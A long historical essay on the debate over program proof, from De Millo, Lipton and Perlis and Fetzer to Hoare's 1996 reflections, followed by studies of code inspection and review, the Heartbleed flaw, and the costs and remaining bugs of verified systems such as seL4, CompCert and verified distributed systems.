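The best-known attack on program proof is *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, by the computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979). Their argument starts from how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. By one estimate they quote, mathematicians publish 200,000 theorems a year, and others ignore most of them and later contradict some. Alfred Kempe's proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before somebody found the flaw. An American and a Japanese group once announced contradictory results in topology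 and exchanged their proofs, which were full of calculation. Neither could find a mistake in the other's proof, and the Japanese group backed down only when a third proof supported the American result.

On this account, a theorem becomes believable through what other mathematicians do with it after the proof is written. They read the proof and put it into their own words. They find other proofs of the same result, generalize it, and use it in work that would go wrong if it were false. Gauss alone found at least half a dozen proofs of one law about prime numbers.

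The second premise is that nothing like this will happen to a program proof, because such proofs are long without being deep and nobody "is ever going to read" one. De Millo and colleagues imagined a programmer who feeds 300 lines of code to a verifier and gets back 20,000 lines of proof and the word "VERIFIED". Since nobody can read, discuss or reuse those lines, the programmer can only take them on faith. They concluded that program verification was "bound to fail".

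Dijkstra had already answered an earlier version of the paper, presented at a 1977 conference. In *A political pamphlet from the Middle Ages*, he agreed that mathematicians depend on communication and that long formal proofs convince nobody, but he denied that program proofs had to be long. He called the paper's assumption of 66 lines of proof for each line of program a caricature that ignored the researchers who were regularly exchanging short, elegant proofs. He thought a good formal argument was the most concise way to convey understanding. His reply works for the kind of program that he and his colleagues wrote about, but he did not show that anybody could write an elegant proof of a payroll system.

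W. D. Maurer, who had worked on verification for years, supported Dijkstra on small programs in a letter published in November 1979 in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*, in Communications of the ACM. De Millo and colleagues had joked that anyone who ran into the hall to announce a verification would become an outcast, and Maurer had done almost that. A colleague could not work out why a sorting program always stops. The program moves along a list of 100 numbers and swaps neighbours that are out of order. It steps back one place after a swap and otherwise steps forward, so its position goes up and down. Maurer was a mile down the interstate when he thought of counting all the out-of-order pairs in the list, and he drove back to tell his colleague.

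With a little experiment, this gave 2U − I + 99, a decreasing quantity of the kind Turing had asked for. A step forward without a swap adds 1 to I, so the quantity falls by 1. A swap followed by a step back lowers U and I by 1 each, so the quantity also falls by 1. At the start of the list the program cannot step back, so it swaps and steps forward, and the quantity falls by 3. The quantity is never negative, because I is at most 99 whenever the program makes a comparison.

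The three critics replied that Maurer could enjoy thinking about eleven lines of sorting code because they were compact and interesting. They doubted that he would enjoy thinking about a report writer in an accounting package, because the code of that kind they had seen was valuable but very boring.

Maurer also hoped that people would come to trust verifiers as they had come to trust compilers. Programmers once translated their programs into machine instructions by hand, and many objected when compilers took over, but now hardly anyone reads the instructions that a compiler produces. A machine can check even a very long proof quickly. *Principia Mathematica*, in which Whitehead and Russell derived the elements of mathematics from logic, has 1,907 pages of formulas. Assuming 35 lines a page, 100,000 instructions a line and a million instructions a second, Maurer calculated that a computer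 of 1979 could check the whole book in under two hours.

De Millo and colleagues had expected this response and thought fully automatic verifiers were out of the question. They cited Albert Meyer's result that a machine able to decide every formula of up to a thousand bits in a certain simple theory would have to fill the observable universe, even if its parts were the size of protons. This limit applies to any prover, human or mechanical, but it concerns the hardest formulas in the theory, and the critics gave no evidence that ordinary programs produce such formulas. Dijkstra wrote "As if that matters!" and pointed out that most theories contain simple statements with no proof at all. Maurer added that a verifier can be useful without being fully automatic, since the programmer can supply the assertions.

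The objection about readers is therefore about human attention, and a mechanical checker mostly resolves it. People still have to examine the checker, but one program can check every proof, so it can get the kind of scrutiny a famous theorem gets. The critics had a stronger case about the specification, which people also have to read.

### Specifications and changing programs

People's requirements for a program are informal and the program is formal, so somebody has to make an informal step from one to the other. De Millo and colleagues thought this self-evident and were distressed to learn that it was controversial. A proof that a program agrees with its specification is worth something only if the two were derived independently. In practice, when they disagree, programmers change one using what they know about the other. After enough of these changes, agreement is not much evidence that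 either is right.

Maurer conceded the first point, writing that "we have no way of proving what users want". He expected the bugs in verified programs to resemble a work-to-rule strike, in which employees obey every rule to the letter. A verified program might send out a cheque for $0.00 because nobody had specified that it shouldn't. Both problems would remain even if proofs became easy to produce, no matter who wrote them.

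Long specifications are partly a problem of labour. The critics' extreme example was the French national railway's payroll, which needed more than 3,000 pay rates, including separate ones for uphill and downhill. They also cited an estimate that user interfaces and error messages make up more than half the code in a real system, and they considered such code unverifiable by definition. Joshua Turner of Penn Mutual Life wrote to Communications of the ACM that a specification precise enough for a machine is itself a program, about as long as the one it specifies and as likely to contain mistakes. This is roughly true of a payroll but not of sorting, where the specification "the same items, in order" is much shorter than any fast sorting program. More labour could produce a formal list of the railway's pay rates, but someone who knows the railway would still have to judge whether they were right.

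The last main premise is that real programs keep changing. The specifications of production systems vary "daily or hourly", and altering one line can wreck a program in ways nobody predicted. De Millo and colleagues saw no reason a proof should carry over to a program that differs by a single line, or many small proofs should add up to a large one. A researcher might spend two or three years verifying an important piece of software, but only if the software stayed the same.

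Maurer called this one of the paper's most important fallacies. Programmers do not make changes at random, even though a random change to a correct program usually breaks it. Each subroutine has its own precondition and postcondition, and the proof of any code that calls it relies only on those conditions. If a programmer rewrites the body of an absolute-value function and proves that it still meets its conditions, the proofs of all its callers remain valid. A program with n subroutines needs n + 1 proofs, one for each subroutine and one for the main program. Maurer admitted that some language features, such as passing one procedure to another, made this less certain.

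His answer is right about changes that leave the contracts alone, but many changes add something new to what the program does. Richard Hill of A.C. Nielsen, who could not recall a case in which a proof would have helped him, cited a survey of 69 data-processing organizations that spent 48 percent of their staff hours on maintenance and enhancement. Enhancements for users took 40 percent of that time, while emergency fixes and routine debugging took 17 percent. An enhancement often changes a contract, and then somebody must revise the proof of every caller that relied on it. That work would shrink if proofs were easy to redo, but somebody would still have to decide whether each new contract is the right one.

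In 1979 program proofs were prohibitively expensive. Maurer offered to prove a two-page cheque-writing program for about $10,000 and agreed that this was not worth the money. The critics noted that nobody had yet verified a working system. They wanted programmers to aim for reliability as engineers understand it, which never means perfection, by reusing general components that many people had examined. In their reply to the letters, they said there was "absolutely no objective evidence" that proof was as effective as even improvised testing.

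The computer scientist Leslie Lamport drew the opposite conclusion from the same comparison with mathematics. In his letter, he called a program without an argument for its correctness a conjecture. The journal's rules for publishing programs specified dialects of Fortran and styles of indentation but required no demonstration of correctness. He proposed requiring authors to convince readers as mathematicians do, which calls for readable arguments but not formal proofs.

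The paper still annoys some readers. Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach?*, reports that when Harry Lewis of Harvard chose it for a collection of classic papers, a colleague objected that it was "a polemical overreach."

### Fetzer's objection about physical machines

The philosopher James Fetzer made a different argument in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He granted that people can prove things about algorithms, because algorithms are logical structures. But a program, in his sense, also causes a physical machine to do something, and he argued that logic alone can't establish what the machine will do without evidence from experience. He concluded that verification as a "completely reliable method for guaranteeing program performance is not even a theoretical possibility".

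Gerhart and Yelowitz had already found an example of such a gap. A textbook on careful reasoning about programs gave a loop that searches a table of N entries. The loop continues while the position is at most N and the entry there differs from the key. If the key is absent, the position reaches N + 1 and the first condition is false. In logic, "false and anything" is false, so the loop should stop. But when Gerhart and Yelowitz ran the experiment on an IBM computer in December 1975, all but one of the PL/I compilers also evaluated the second condition, so the program looked up entry N + 1, which doesn't exist, and failed.

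A better model of the language would have exposed that error, and a model can also include the compiler and the processor. Fetzer's point is that a proof, whoever writes it, always applies to a model of the machine and cannot show that a particular memory chip will work tomorrow. Tests have an advantage here because they exercise the compiler and the physical hardware along with the program, though only for the inputs somebody tries.

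Verification researchers accepted that hardware can fail. In March 1989, a group of them, including Gerhart, protested in *Editorial Process Verification*, published in Communications of the ACM, that Fetzer had misrepresented their goals by assuming they wanted an absolute guarantee, and that the journal should not have published him. The complaint about goals is mostly fair, since Maurer had written ten years earlier that a proof does not cover the machine unless somebody extends it to do so. But some advocates had invited the charge. The designers of Euclid, a language for verified programs, made no special provision for handling run-time errors, on the grounds that they "should not occur in verified programs". De Millo and colleagues had quoted this and compared it to confidence in the Titanic.

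Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, remembers the article as claiming that program verification is impossible, and refutes that claim in a few lines. If the specification is a statement that is always true, every real program on every real machine meets it, and the proof takes one step. This shows that verification is possible, but the verified program may do nothing useful. The more substantial answer is that a proof depends on a model of the machine, just as an engineer's load calculation for a beam depends on a model of the beam.

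Some programmers thought Fetzer had shown much more than he had. In an internet discussion group, Decot and Flame Bait (1990) argued about why nobody proves programs. Decot blamed slow and expensive theorem provers, a shortage of suitable compilers, and programmers too lazy to write invariants. Flame Bait cited Fetzer's article as showing that nobody could write a program prover at all. Fetzer's argument does not support this, because it concerns what a proof can guarantee, not whether a machine can find one. Decot's reasons all concern effort and tools, so AI systems that could write proofs with little effort would weaken objections like his, but they would not affect Fetzer's.

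### What Hoare conceded in 1996

By the mid-1990s, advocates of proof also had to explain why software worked much better than they had predicted, even though very little of it had been formally proved. Hoare (1996) acknowledged this in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* He wrote that twenty years earlier it had been reasonable to expect errors to limit the size of programs, since professional code reached customers with roughly one to ten errors per thousand lines. Yet telephone exchanges now ran continuously on tens of millions of lines and took thousands of updates a year. Hoare also cited Mackenzie's analysis of several thousand deaths reliably attributed to dependence on computers. Software errors explained only ten or so of them, most from wrong radiation doses in cancer treatment.

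Hoare found most of the explanation in practices that other engineers also use. One was testing, which he already saw as a test of the programmer. The success of debugging puzzled him more, because fixing errors one at a time ought to work as badly as swatting mosquitoes without draining the swamp. He suggested that software has two populations of errors, one that causes trouble at once and another that hardly ever does. Most people use a program in a few stereotyped ways, so early use exposes the first kind.

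Hoare supposed that a typical gentle error remaining in a system would not occur again for 5,000 years, and that users still reported a hundred new ones a year. The system must then contain about half a million such errors. Fixing every reported error for a thousand years would remove a hundred thousand, or 20 percent, if the repairs introduced no new ones. Hoare concluded that after a certain stage it is better to leave such errors alone. He called the division of errors into two populations a conjecture and asked researchers to test it. The estimate also assumes that users run into errors by chance, but an attacker can search for a rare input that triggers an error and then use it at will.

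Programmers also over-engineered their systems. They rechecked for conditions that other code had supposedly ruled out, and they distrusted every message from outside. Some systems ran "software audits", which looked for implausible records and reset them to safe values. The audits lengthened the average time between crashes of one kind of system from hours to months. Losing an occasional call is acceptable in a telephone exchange, but Hoare warned against using the same technique in air traffic control.

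Hoare thought the research on proof had still been worthwhile. He credited theorists with two changes: programmers had largely given up unrestricted jumps from one part of a program to another, and compilers checked that each variable held the right type of data. He thought programs with jumps were hard for people to understand for the same reason that it was hard to prove things about them. He still wanted proof for a few critical parts of large systems, such as the code that stops two processes from changing the same data at once. Errors there can escape testing for years and then cost millions.

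The first practice on Hoare's list was management, particularly review. At each stage, from planning to test results, the designer or programmer had to explain the work to colleagues and give reasons for believing it correct. If the colleagues weren't satisfied, the work had to be redone. Most of the discussion was informal, and Hoare thought that preconditions, postconditions and invariants would improve it even if nobody proved them formally. He wrote that each line in a chain of reasoning depends on at most two earlier lines, whereas the correctness of a line of code can depend on every other line in the system.

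## How code review became the usual check and what it catches, 1976 to 2024

The kind of review that Hoare credited in 1996 goes back to Michael Fagan, a manager at IBM who turned it into a measured procedure. Fagan had started in hardware, where an error in the silicon means scrapping the part. He had asked teams of engineers to study designs that had passed testing, and they found many defects. He moved to software in 1971 and tried the same with programs. In *A History of Software Inspections* (2001), he recalled that colleagues ridiculed him and told him to manage projects the way everyone else did.

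### Fagan's inspections

Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976) describes an inspection by about four people. A moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, runs it. The others are the designer, the coder, and a tester.

Each participant first studies the material alone, along with a list of the errors that recent inspections found most often. When the team meets to inspect a design, the coder usually paraphrases it aloud, covering every branch at least once, while the others look for errors. When somebody finds one, the moderator writes down its type and severity. Nobody may search for a solution during the meeting, because Fagan thought a team works best with one objective at a time. Afterwards the author fixes the errors and the moderator checks the fixes. If more than 5 percent of the material has changed, the team inspects all of it again.

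Fagan's inspections were slow. He found that most teams became less effective after two hours, so he limited each meeting to that length. For systems code, he planned on 125 lines an hour for preparation and 150 lines an hour in the meeting. At those rates, four people need about 59 working hours in total to inspect a thousand lines, not including the time to fix any defects.

Fagan's sample error list shows what such a group could find. In one entry, the program checks names one time too few, and in another it uses the wrong variable while counting spaces. A third entry reads "the design should allow for the occurrence of a period in a last name." A proof would miss this third error if the specification had the same gap as the design, but a reader who knows of surnames like St. John can notice it.

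The best-known result in the paper comes from the insurance company Aetna, where two programmers wrote a business program of 4,439 statements. Inspections found 38 errors per thousand statements, and unit tests found another 8. Acceptance testing and the first six months of use revealed no more, so inspections found 82 percent of the known errors. The work took 46.5 programmer-days, including inspection meetings, compared with a forecast of 62. In a systems programming project, inspections found about two thirds of the errors reported during development.

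### What "60 to 65 percent" measures

People who defend code review often quote a defect detection rate of 60 to 65 percent. LeadDev's *Shipping faster, thinking less?* (2026) reports this rate for formal inspections, compared with about 30 percent for most forms of testing. *State of the Practice for Medical Imaging Software* (2024) gives the same range and adds that inspections often exceed 85 percent. Both attribute the figure to work published in 2008 by Capers Jones, a consultant who collected data on software projects.

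Jones (1996), in *Software Defect Removal Efficiency*, defined defect removal efficiency as the percentage of bugs that reviews, inspections and tests eliminate. According to IfSQ's *Inspection catches 70% of defects*, the same article put the combined removal efficiency of design and code inspections at 70 percent or more. In a later paper with the same title, Jones (2021) estimated that American projects in 2011, using all methods together, removed about 85 percent of defects before delivery. He thought that exceeding 95 percent required inspections and automatic code analysis as well as tests.

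The detection rate for inspections is the number of errors they found divided by the total number of errors present. Nobody knows that total, so in practice people use the number of errors found so far by any means. At Aetna, that included everything found up to six months after release. A rare error of the kind Hoare described in 1996 would probably never enter the count, so the rate is weak evidence of how often inspections catch such errors.

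The figure also describes formal inspection, which involves preparation, assigned roles and a slow pace. LeadDev quotes it in support of ordinary peer review, which is usually one colleague reading a change on a screen. Jones's measure doesn't show that this kind of review catches 60 percent of defects. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) wrongly attributes the 82 percent result from Aetna to an IBM system.

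### From meetings to small changes

Formal inspection never became the norm. *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects* (Rigby, German and colleagues, 2014) reports that few companies adopted it, because developers and organizations complained about the time and cost. Fagan blamed managers' fear of delay. Inspections took 20 to 30 percent of the effort in the first half of a project, and the savings came later. Meetings also had to wait until everybody was free. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) cites Votta's finding that scheduling wasted 20 percent of the time a traditional inspection took from start to finish.

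Open-source projects, whose contributors often live in different countries, developed a less demanding method. A contributor emailed a patch, a list of the lines to add and remove, to the project's mailing list. Other members replied with objections, and a core developer added the patch to the program once it seemed good enough. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) reports that most large open-source projects reviewed code remotely, through mailing lists and issue trackers, until the late 2000s. Reviewers then began using web and desktop tools that keep track of reviews, display the old and new lines side by side, and let them attach comments to particular lines. Microsoft built one called CodeFlow, which more than 40,000 of its developers had used by 2013, and GitHub offers the same features through "pull requests".

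At Google, Sadowski and colleagues interviewed 12 employees, surveyed 44 and analysed the logs of about 9 million reviewed changes. Google's review process differs from Fagan's procedure in almost every way.

| | Fagan's code inspection (1976) | Google's code review (2014 to 2016) |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | about four, with assigned roles | usually one |
| Amount of code | up to about 300 lines in a two-hour meeting | median change of 24 lines |
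| Timing | scheduled meetings | median under four hours from request to approval |
| Main purpose | finding errors | code that other developers can understand |

The purpose in the last row comes from the early employee who introduced code review at Google to force developers to write code that others could understand. This employee regarded any bugs found as a bonus. Most changes at Google get no comments apart from the approval. All 44 developers surveyed about a recent change said they found code review at Google valuable, though only 2 said the comments had found a bug.

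### Why review spread and proof did not

Code review takes little time per change. The median Google developer reviewed four changes a week, and the median reviewing time was 2.6 hours a week. Dividing these medians gives roughly 40 minutes per change. A company can start with one team and no new tools, and can stop at any time.

Code review does not need a formal specification, because reviewers rely on the author's description and their own experience. Without a specification, a formal verifier can check little beyond the rules of the programming language. Review also works for any programming language and for material other than code. Fagan's teams inspected flowcharts and designs written in ordinary English.

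Code review also has benefits besides finding errors. Microsoft managers told Bacchelli and Bird that it trains junior developers, creates "backup developers" for code that only one person understands, and stops anyone from secretly making a change that breaks something. At Google, developers in their first year typically got more than twice as many comments per change as longer-serving colleagues, and Sadowski and colleagues take this as a sign that the newer developers were learning from the others. A machine-checked proof provides none of these benefits. Review also gives ordinary code human readers, which De Millo and colleagues thought program proofs would never have.

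### What reviewers comment on

Bacchelli and Bird compared what Microsoft's staff wanted from code review with what they got. They interviewed 17 people while watching them review code, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments into categories. Finding defects was the top reason for review for 44 percent of each surveyed group. But only 14 percent of the comments were about defects, while 29 percent suggested improvements such as making code clearer or removing unused lines. Of the 78 comments about defects, 65 concerned logical slips and five concerned security. Most of the logical slips were simple, such as a wrong condition or a forgotten special case.

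Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, had found a similar pattern using a different method. Mäntylä sat in on nine review meetings at a company that makes engineering software, recorded them, and classified all 388 findings. The researchers also collected 371 findings from 23 reviews by students. About three quarters of the findings in the two sets concerned how easily somebody could understand or change the code later, such as an uninformative name or a function in the wrong module, and did not affect what the program visibly did.

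Several other counts roughly agree with theirs. Mäntylä and Lassenius also report the count by Siy and Votta, who first suggested that most findings are of this kind.

| Material | Counted by | Share concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 130 inspection sessions | Siy and Votta | 18% |
| 9 company reviews | Mäntylä and Lassenius | about 20% |
| 23 student reviews | Mäntylä and Lassenius | 13% |
| 570 comments at Microsoft | Bacchelli and Bird | 14% |
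| over 1,400 changes in two open-source projects | *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* | about 25% |

The percentages are low partly because the company's programmers had already tried out their code before review, which removed the errors that show up at once. The other findings are also useful. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an experiment by Bandi and others that compared two versions of a program that did the same thing. Adding a feature took 28 percent longer in the badly structured version, and fixing an error took 36 percent longer. Tests that run a program cannot find bad structure, and neither can a proof that the program meets its specification.

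Code reviews at Microsoft have found some bugs, since 65 comments in Bacchelli and Bird's sample pointed out logical errors. *The End of Code Review* (2026) cites a harsher verdict by Czerwonka and colleagues, that reviews there "do not find bugs", which is too strong if taken literally. But the number of comments does not show how many errors the reviewers missed. Measuring that requires planting errors in the code and checking which ones reviewers find.

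### An experiment with planted flaws

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 volunteers, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience, to review about 140 lines of Java for managing employees' vacations. The researchers did not tell the volunteers that the study was about security. They randomly assigned each volunteer one of two versions of the code, both of which failed to check something a user typed in.

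In one version, the program looked up an employee by pasting the employee number directly into a database query. A user who typed `' or '1'='1` instead of a number would make the query's condition always true. This attack, SQL injection, appears in textbooks, and 52 of 80 reviewers (65 percent) found the flaw. In the other version, employees could buy extra vacation days, and the program multiplied the number of days by a price. It accepted negative numbers, so an employee could buy −10 days and receive money. Only 14 of 66 reviewers (21 percent) found this flaw.

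Both versions also contained an ordinary bug in a special case, which about half of the reviewers found. The two groups did not differ significantly on this bug, so the gap between 65 and 21 percent is unlikely to come from one group trying harder. The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind. Those who had missed it were allowed to look again, and sixty still did not find it.

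The volunteers were unpaid (the researchers gave five dollars to charity for each of them) and did not know the code, so a team that owns the code might do better. Still, the vacation flaw can be explained in one line and requires no special knowledge of security. A verifier would have flagged it only if somebody had specified that the price must never be negative, and anyone who thought to specify that would nearly have found the flaw already.

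### Heartbleed

A similar unchecked number caused Heartbleed, one of the most serious security flaws of the 2010s, in OpenSSL, a library that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. In 2011 Robin Seggelmann, a doctoral student in Germany, wrote code for OpenSSL's "heartbeat" messages, which let one computer check that another is still connected. Stephen Henson, a core OpenSSL developer, reviewed the code and added it on 31 December 2011. The code reached users in March 2012, and the flaw became public in April 2014.

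A heartbeat message contains some data and a number giving the data's length. The receiver copies that many bytes into its reply. Seggelmann's code never compared the stated length with the size of the message received. An attacker could send a single byte and state a length of 65,535, and the server would return that byte followed by about 64 kilobytes of adjacent memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys.

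RFC 6520, the internet standard for heartbeats, which Seggelmann co-wrote, says in plain English that the receiver must discard a message whose stated length is too large. He later told the Sydney Morning Herald that he had forgotten to validate the length and that the reviewer had apparently not noticed either. The mistake is hard to see because it is a missing check before an ordinary copying instruction, and none of the lines present looks wrong.

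A verifier would have treated this flaw differently from the negative vacation days. Reading past the end of a block of memory breaks the rules of C, so Frama-C's check for runtime errors would require a proof that the length is within bounds, even if nobody had thought of the attack. Verifying OpenSSL might still have cost too much in 2011.

The Finnish company Codenomicon and Neel Mehta of Google found Heartbleed independently. Codenomicon found it while improving a tool for fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of semi-random inputs to make it crash. Mehta found it by reading OpenSSL line by line, but he was an expert looking specifically for security problems, which ordinary reviewers seldom do. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024) reports that about 1 percent of review comments address security.

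### What reviewers need from the author

Reviewers are good at spotting problems visible in the changed lines, such as confusing names, duplicated code, a reversed condition, or a well-known mistake like SQL injection. A reviewer who knows the subject can also notice that the design is wrong. Reviewers are poor at catching missing checks, errors involving rare values such as `INT_MIN`, and errors that depend on code outside the change.

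The people Bacchelli and Bird interviewed said that the main difficulty in review is understanding the change, especially why the author made it. Programmers in the survey said that finding defects required more understanding than any other aim of review. Ninety-one percent said that unfamiliar files took them longer to review, and 82 percent said that reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, mostly describing it as deeper. When the written description was not enough, reviewers sent emails, ran the code or, in 20 to 40 percent of cases, talked to the author in person. Asking the author assumes that the author had a reason for the change, remembers it and can explain it.

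*Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* cites earlier research on inspections by Porter and colleagues, which found that the reviewers' expertise was the best predictor of how many defects they detected, while changes to the procedure made almost no difference. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) cites studies in which files with defects after release had received less scrutiny, from fewer reviewers and in less time. Those studies show a correlation, and teams that review carefully are probably careful in other ways too.

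Review also depends on there being no more code than people can read. Sadowski and colleagues cite studies in which reviewers made fewer useful comments as changes got larger, and Google urges its developers to keep changes small. A reviewer with too much to read can approve a change without reading it. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) cites research in which 64.7 percent of pull requests drew no comments. Some of those presumably needed none, but the record of an approval without comments is the same whether the reviewer studied the change or never opened it.

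At Google, reviewing code kept pace with writing it because the same developers did both. The median developer wrote about three changes a week and reviewed four.

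## What proving real software cost and left uncovered, 1996 to 2024

In 1979, critics of program proof could say that nobody had verified a working system. By 2009, small groups of researchers had verified a C compiler and an operating-system kernel, both fast enough for practical use. Each project took years of specialist work. Other researchers later searched verified programs for bugs and found some, mostly at the boundaries of what the proofs covered.

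### The seL4 kernel

The kernel is the part of an operating system with unlimited access to the hardware, so one bug in it can undermine every program on the machine. seL4 is a very small kernel, with 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly (individual processor instructions). It leaves jobs such as running disks and network cards to ordinary programs. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported a proof in Isabelle that the C code does only what a specification allows.

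They described the kernel at three levels of detail. The scheduler, for example, chooses which program runs next. The specification, the most abstract level, lets it pick any program that is ready, or none. The middle level, which they first wrote as a prototype in Haskell, searches the waiting programs from the highest priority down and takes the first one that is ready. The C code, the most detailed level, does the same search using arrays and pointers.

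The researchers then proved that each level refines the one above it, meaning that whenever the lower level takes a step, the upper level allows a matching step. The C code therefore refines the specification, and any Hoare triple proved about the specification also holds for the C code. If the proof's assumptions are true, the kernel never crashes, follows a null pointer or gets stuck in a loop while answering a request. This holds even if the programs running on it are malicious, because the model lets them do anything.

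The proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the handling of the processor's caches were correct. It also omitted 1,200 lines of C that start the kernel, which is why Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* counts only 7,500 lines as verified. Klein and colleagues conceded that a cynic could say the proof showed that the code has exactly the same bugs as the specification. They replied that the specification is easier to check, because it is about a third the size of the C code in comparable notation and uses simpler concepts.

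Later work removed some of the assumptions. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein and colleagues, 2014) describes a further two person-years of work that extended the proof to the machine code, so it no longer depended on the compiler. Klein and colleagues also proved that a correctly configured kernel stops programs from changing or reading each other's data without permission. Their model does not include time, so an attacker might still learn something from how long an operation takes.

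The first proof step, from the specification to the Haskell design, led to about 500 changes to the specification and design, roughly half of them related to bugs. Student projects and a port to another processor had already exposed 16 defects in the C code, and the proof exposed another 144. Many of the 144 were typos or misreadings of the design, but many could have crashed the kernel or made it insecure. In one case, the hardware used the value 0xFF to signal "no interrupt", but a line of code checked for zero. The earlier work was not a systematic search for bugs, so these counts can't be used to compare proof with testing.

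The team also designed seL4 to be provable. The verified version runs on a single processor and checks for interrupts only at a few chosen points. Its programmers avoided several features of C, such as `goto` and calls through function pointers. Most existing C programs would need rewriting before the same method could work on them.

### What the seL4 proof cost

The 2014 paper breaks down the work as follows.

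| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Haskell prototype and C code | 2.2 |
| General proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Writing the specifications | 0.5 |
| Proof that the design meets the specification | 8 |
| Proof that the C code meets the design | 3 |
| Total | 22.7 |

Proving the kernel took about nine times as much work as writing it. The proof is about 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or 23 lines for each line of C. Kleppmann puts the effort at half a person-day per line of C.

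The dollar cost depends on what is counted. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* gives $362 per line for all 22.7 person-years, which implies about $139,000 per person-year. Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* gives about $700 per line. He counted 25 person-years, including work the team later discarded, so his figure implies more than $200,000 per person-year.

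The 2014 paper also estimates that a team using the same methods could build and prove a similar new kernel in 8 person-years, or $127 per line, because the tools now exist. The estimate depends on finding people who know how to use those tools.

### The CompCert compiler

A proof about C code is of limited use if the compiler mistranslates the code. CompCert, a C compiler by Xavier Leroy and others, comes with a proof in Rocq that its translation preserves the program's observable behaviour, meaning its inputs and outputs, in order, and whether it finishes. If the source program prints 3 and then 4, the compiled program must do the same, but it may store its numbers in different places or skip a calculation whose result is never used.

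CompCert's correctness theorem applies only when the compiler produces a program, so CompCert may reject a source file without violating the theorem. It also applies only to source programs that follow the rules of C. If a program reads past the end of a block of memory, as OpenSSL did in Heartbleed, the theorem guarantees nothing about what the compiled program does next.

CompCert translates a program through a chain of eleven languages, from C down to assembly. Each step has its own proof, which defines which program states before the step correspond to which states after it, then shows that the two versions stay in correspondence and produce the same outputs as they run. Combining these proofs gives the theorem for the whole compiler. The main benefit, as Leroy points out in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, is that a safety property proved about the source code also holds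 for the compiled program.

*Verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2011) reported that CompCert, a formally verified C compiler, had taken 50,000 lines of Rocq and 4 person-years of work. By 2018, the totals had grown to about 100,000 lines and 6 person-years, according to the Hasp Project's *Formal Verification of Compilers*. CompCert now accepts almost all of the 2011 version of C and produces code for four families of processors.

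### Random tests against eleven compilers

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested CompCert and ten ordinary compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Each program ends by printing a checksum of its variables. The researchers compiled the same program with several compilers and compared the checksums. If one differed from the rest, its compiler was probably wrong. Generating programs with only one correct result was difficult because the C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as the overflow that breaks `abs`.

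In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used open-source compilers. These counts are a poor guide to which compiler is better, because LLVM's developers fixed bugs quickly, which made the next ones easier to find. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. A version of GCC that came with Ubuntu Linux compiled one small function incorrectly, so that it treated 1 as greater than 255.

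CompCert's bugs were in different places from the other compilers'. Six that produced wrong code were in its front end, the first stages of translation, which Leroy had not yet verified. One reversed a comparison involving −1. Partly in response, he extended the proof to cover more of those stages.

Two more bugs came from errors in the model of the PowerPC processor. One PowerPC instruction has only 16 bits for a memory offset, but the model set no limit, so CompCert could generate invalid instructions even though its proof was correct for the model. The assembler, which turns assembly code into machine code, rejected them.

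Yang and colleagues found bugs in the middle stages, where compilers rearrange code to make it faster, of every compiler they tested except CompCert, which they tested using about six years of processor time. Their test generator, Csmith, did not produce floating-point numbers, recursion or strings, so the result covers only part of C. But tests of that part still found bugs in the other ten compilers, which makes this some of the best evidence that proof removes errors that ordinary testing leaves behind.

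Errors in the parts of the CompCert compiler that no proof covers could still lead to wrong code. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) surveys these parts, including the models of C and of the processors and the ways CompCert calls algorithms outside the proof.

### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

A distributed system keeps copies of the same data on several computers so that the service keeps running if one fails. The computers follow a protocol, a set of rules for agreeing on changes even when the network loses, delays or repeats messages. Protocols are well known to be hard to implement correctly, and in the 2010s several research groups proved that their implementations were correct.

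For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three such systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They read the code and specifications, listed each system's assumptions about its surroundings, and wrote tests to check those assumptions. They also ran fuzz tests that repeated and reordered network messages and made disk operations fail. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two, and they also checked all three for known bugs from unverified systems.

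"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" (2017) reported 16 bugs in three systems, none of them in a protocol. Eleven were in the interface between the proved code and the network, disk or memory. For example, Verdi's unproved code for saving snapshots of its data to disk erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely stored, so a crash between the two steps destroyed the data. Another bug was in code that Rocq had generated from a proved program, which crashed if one computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind. A function ran out of memory, which the proof had treated as unlimited. Hoare had warned in 1969 that his method did not account for limits on memory.

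Three bugs were in the verification tools, and two of them interacted. IronFleet's download included a prover that could not start because it came with incompatible library files. A second tool read the verifier's output but stopped before the line that recorded the prover's crash, so it reported that every program had passed, including programs that asserted something false.

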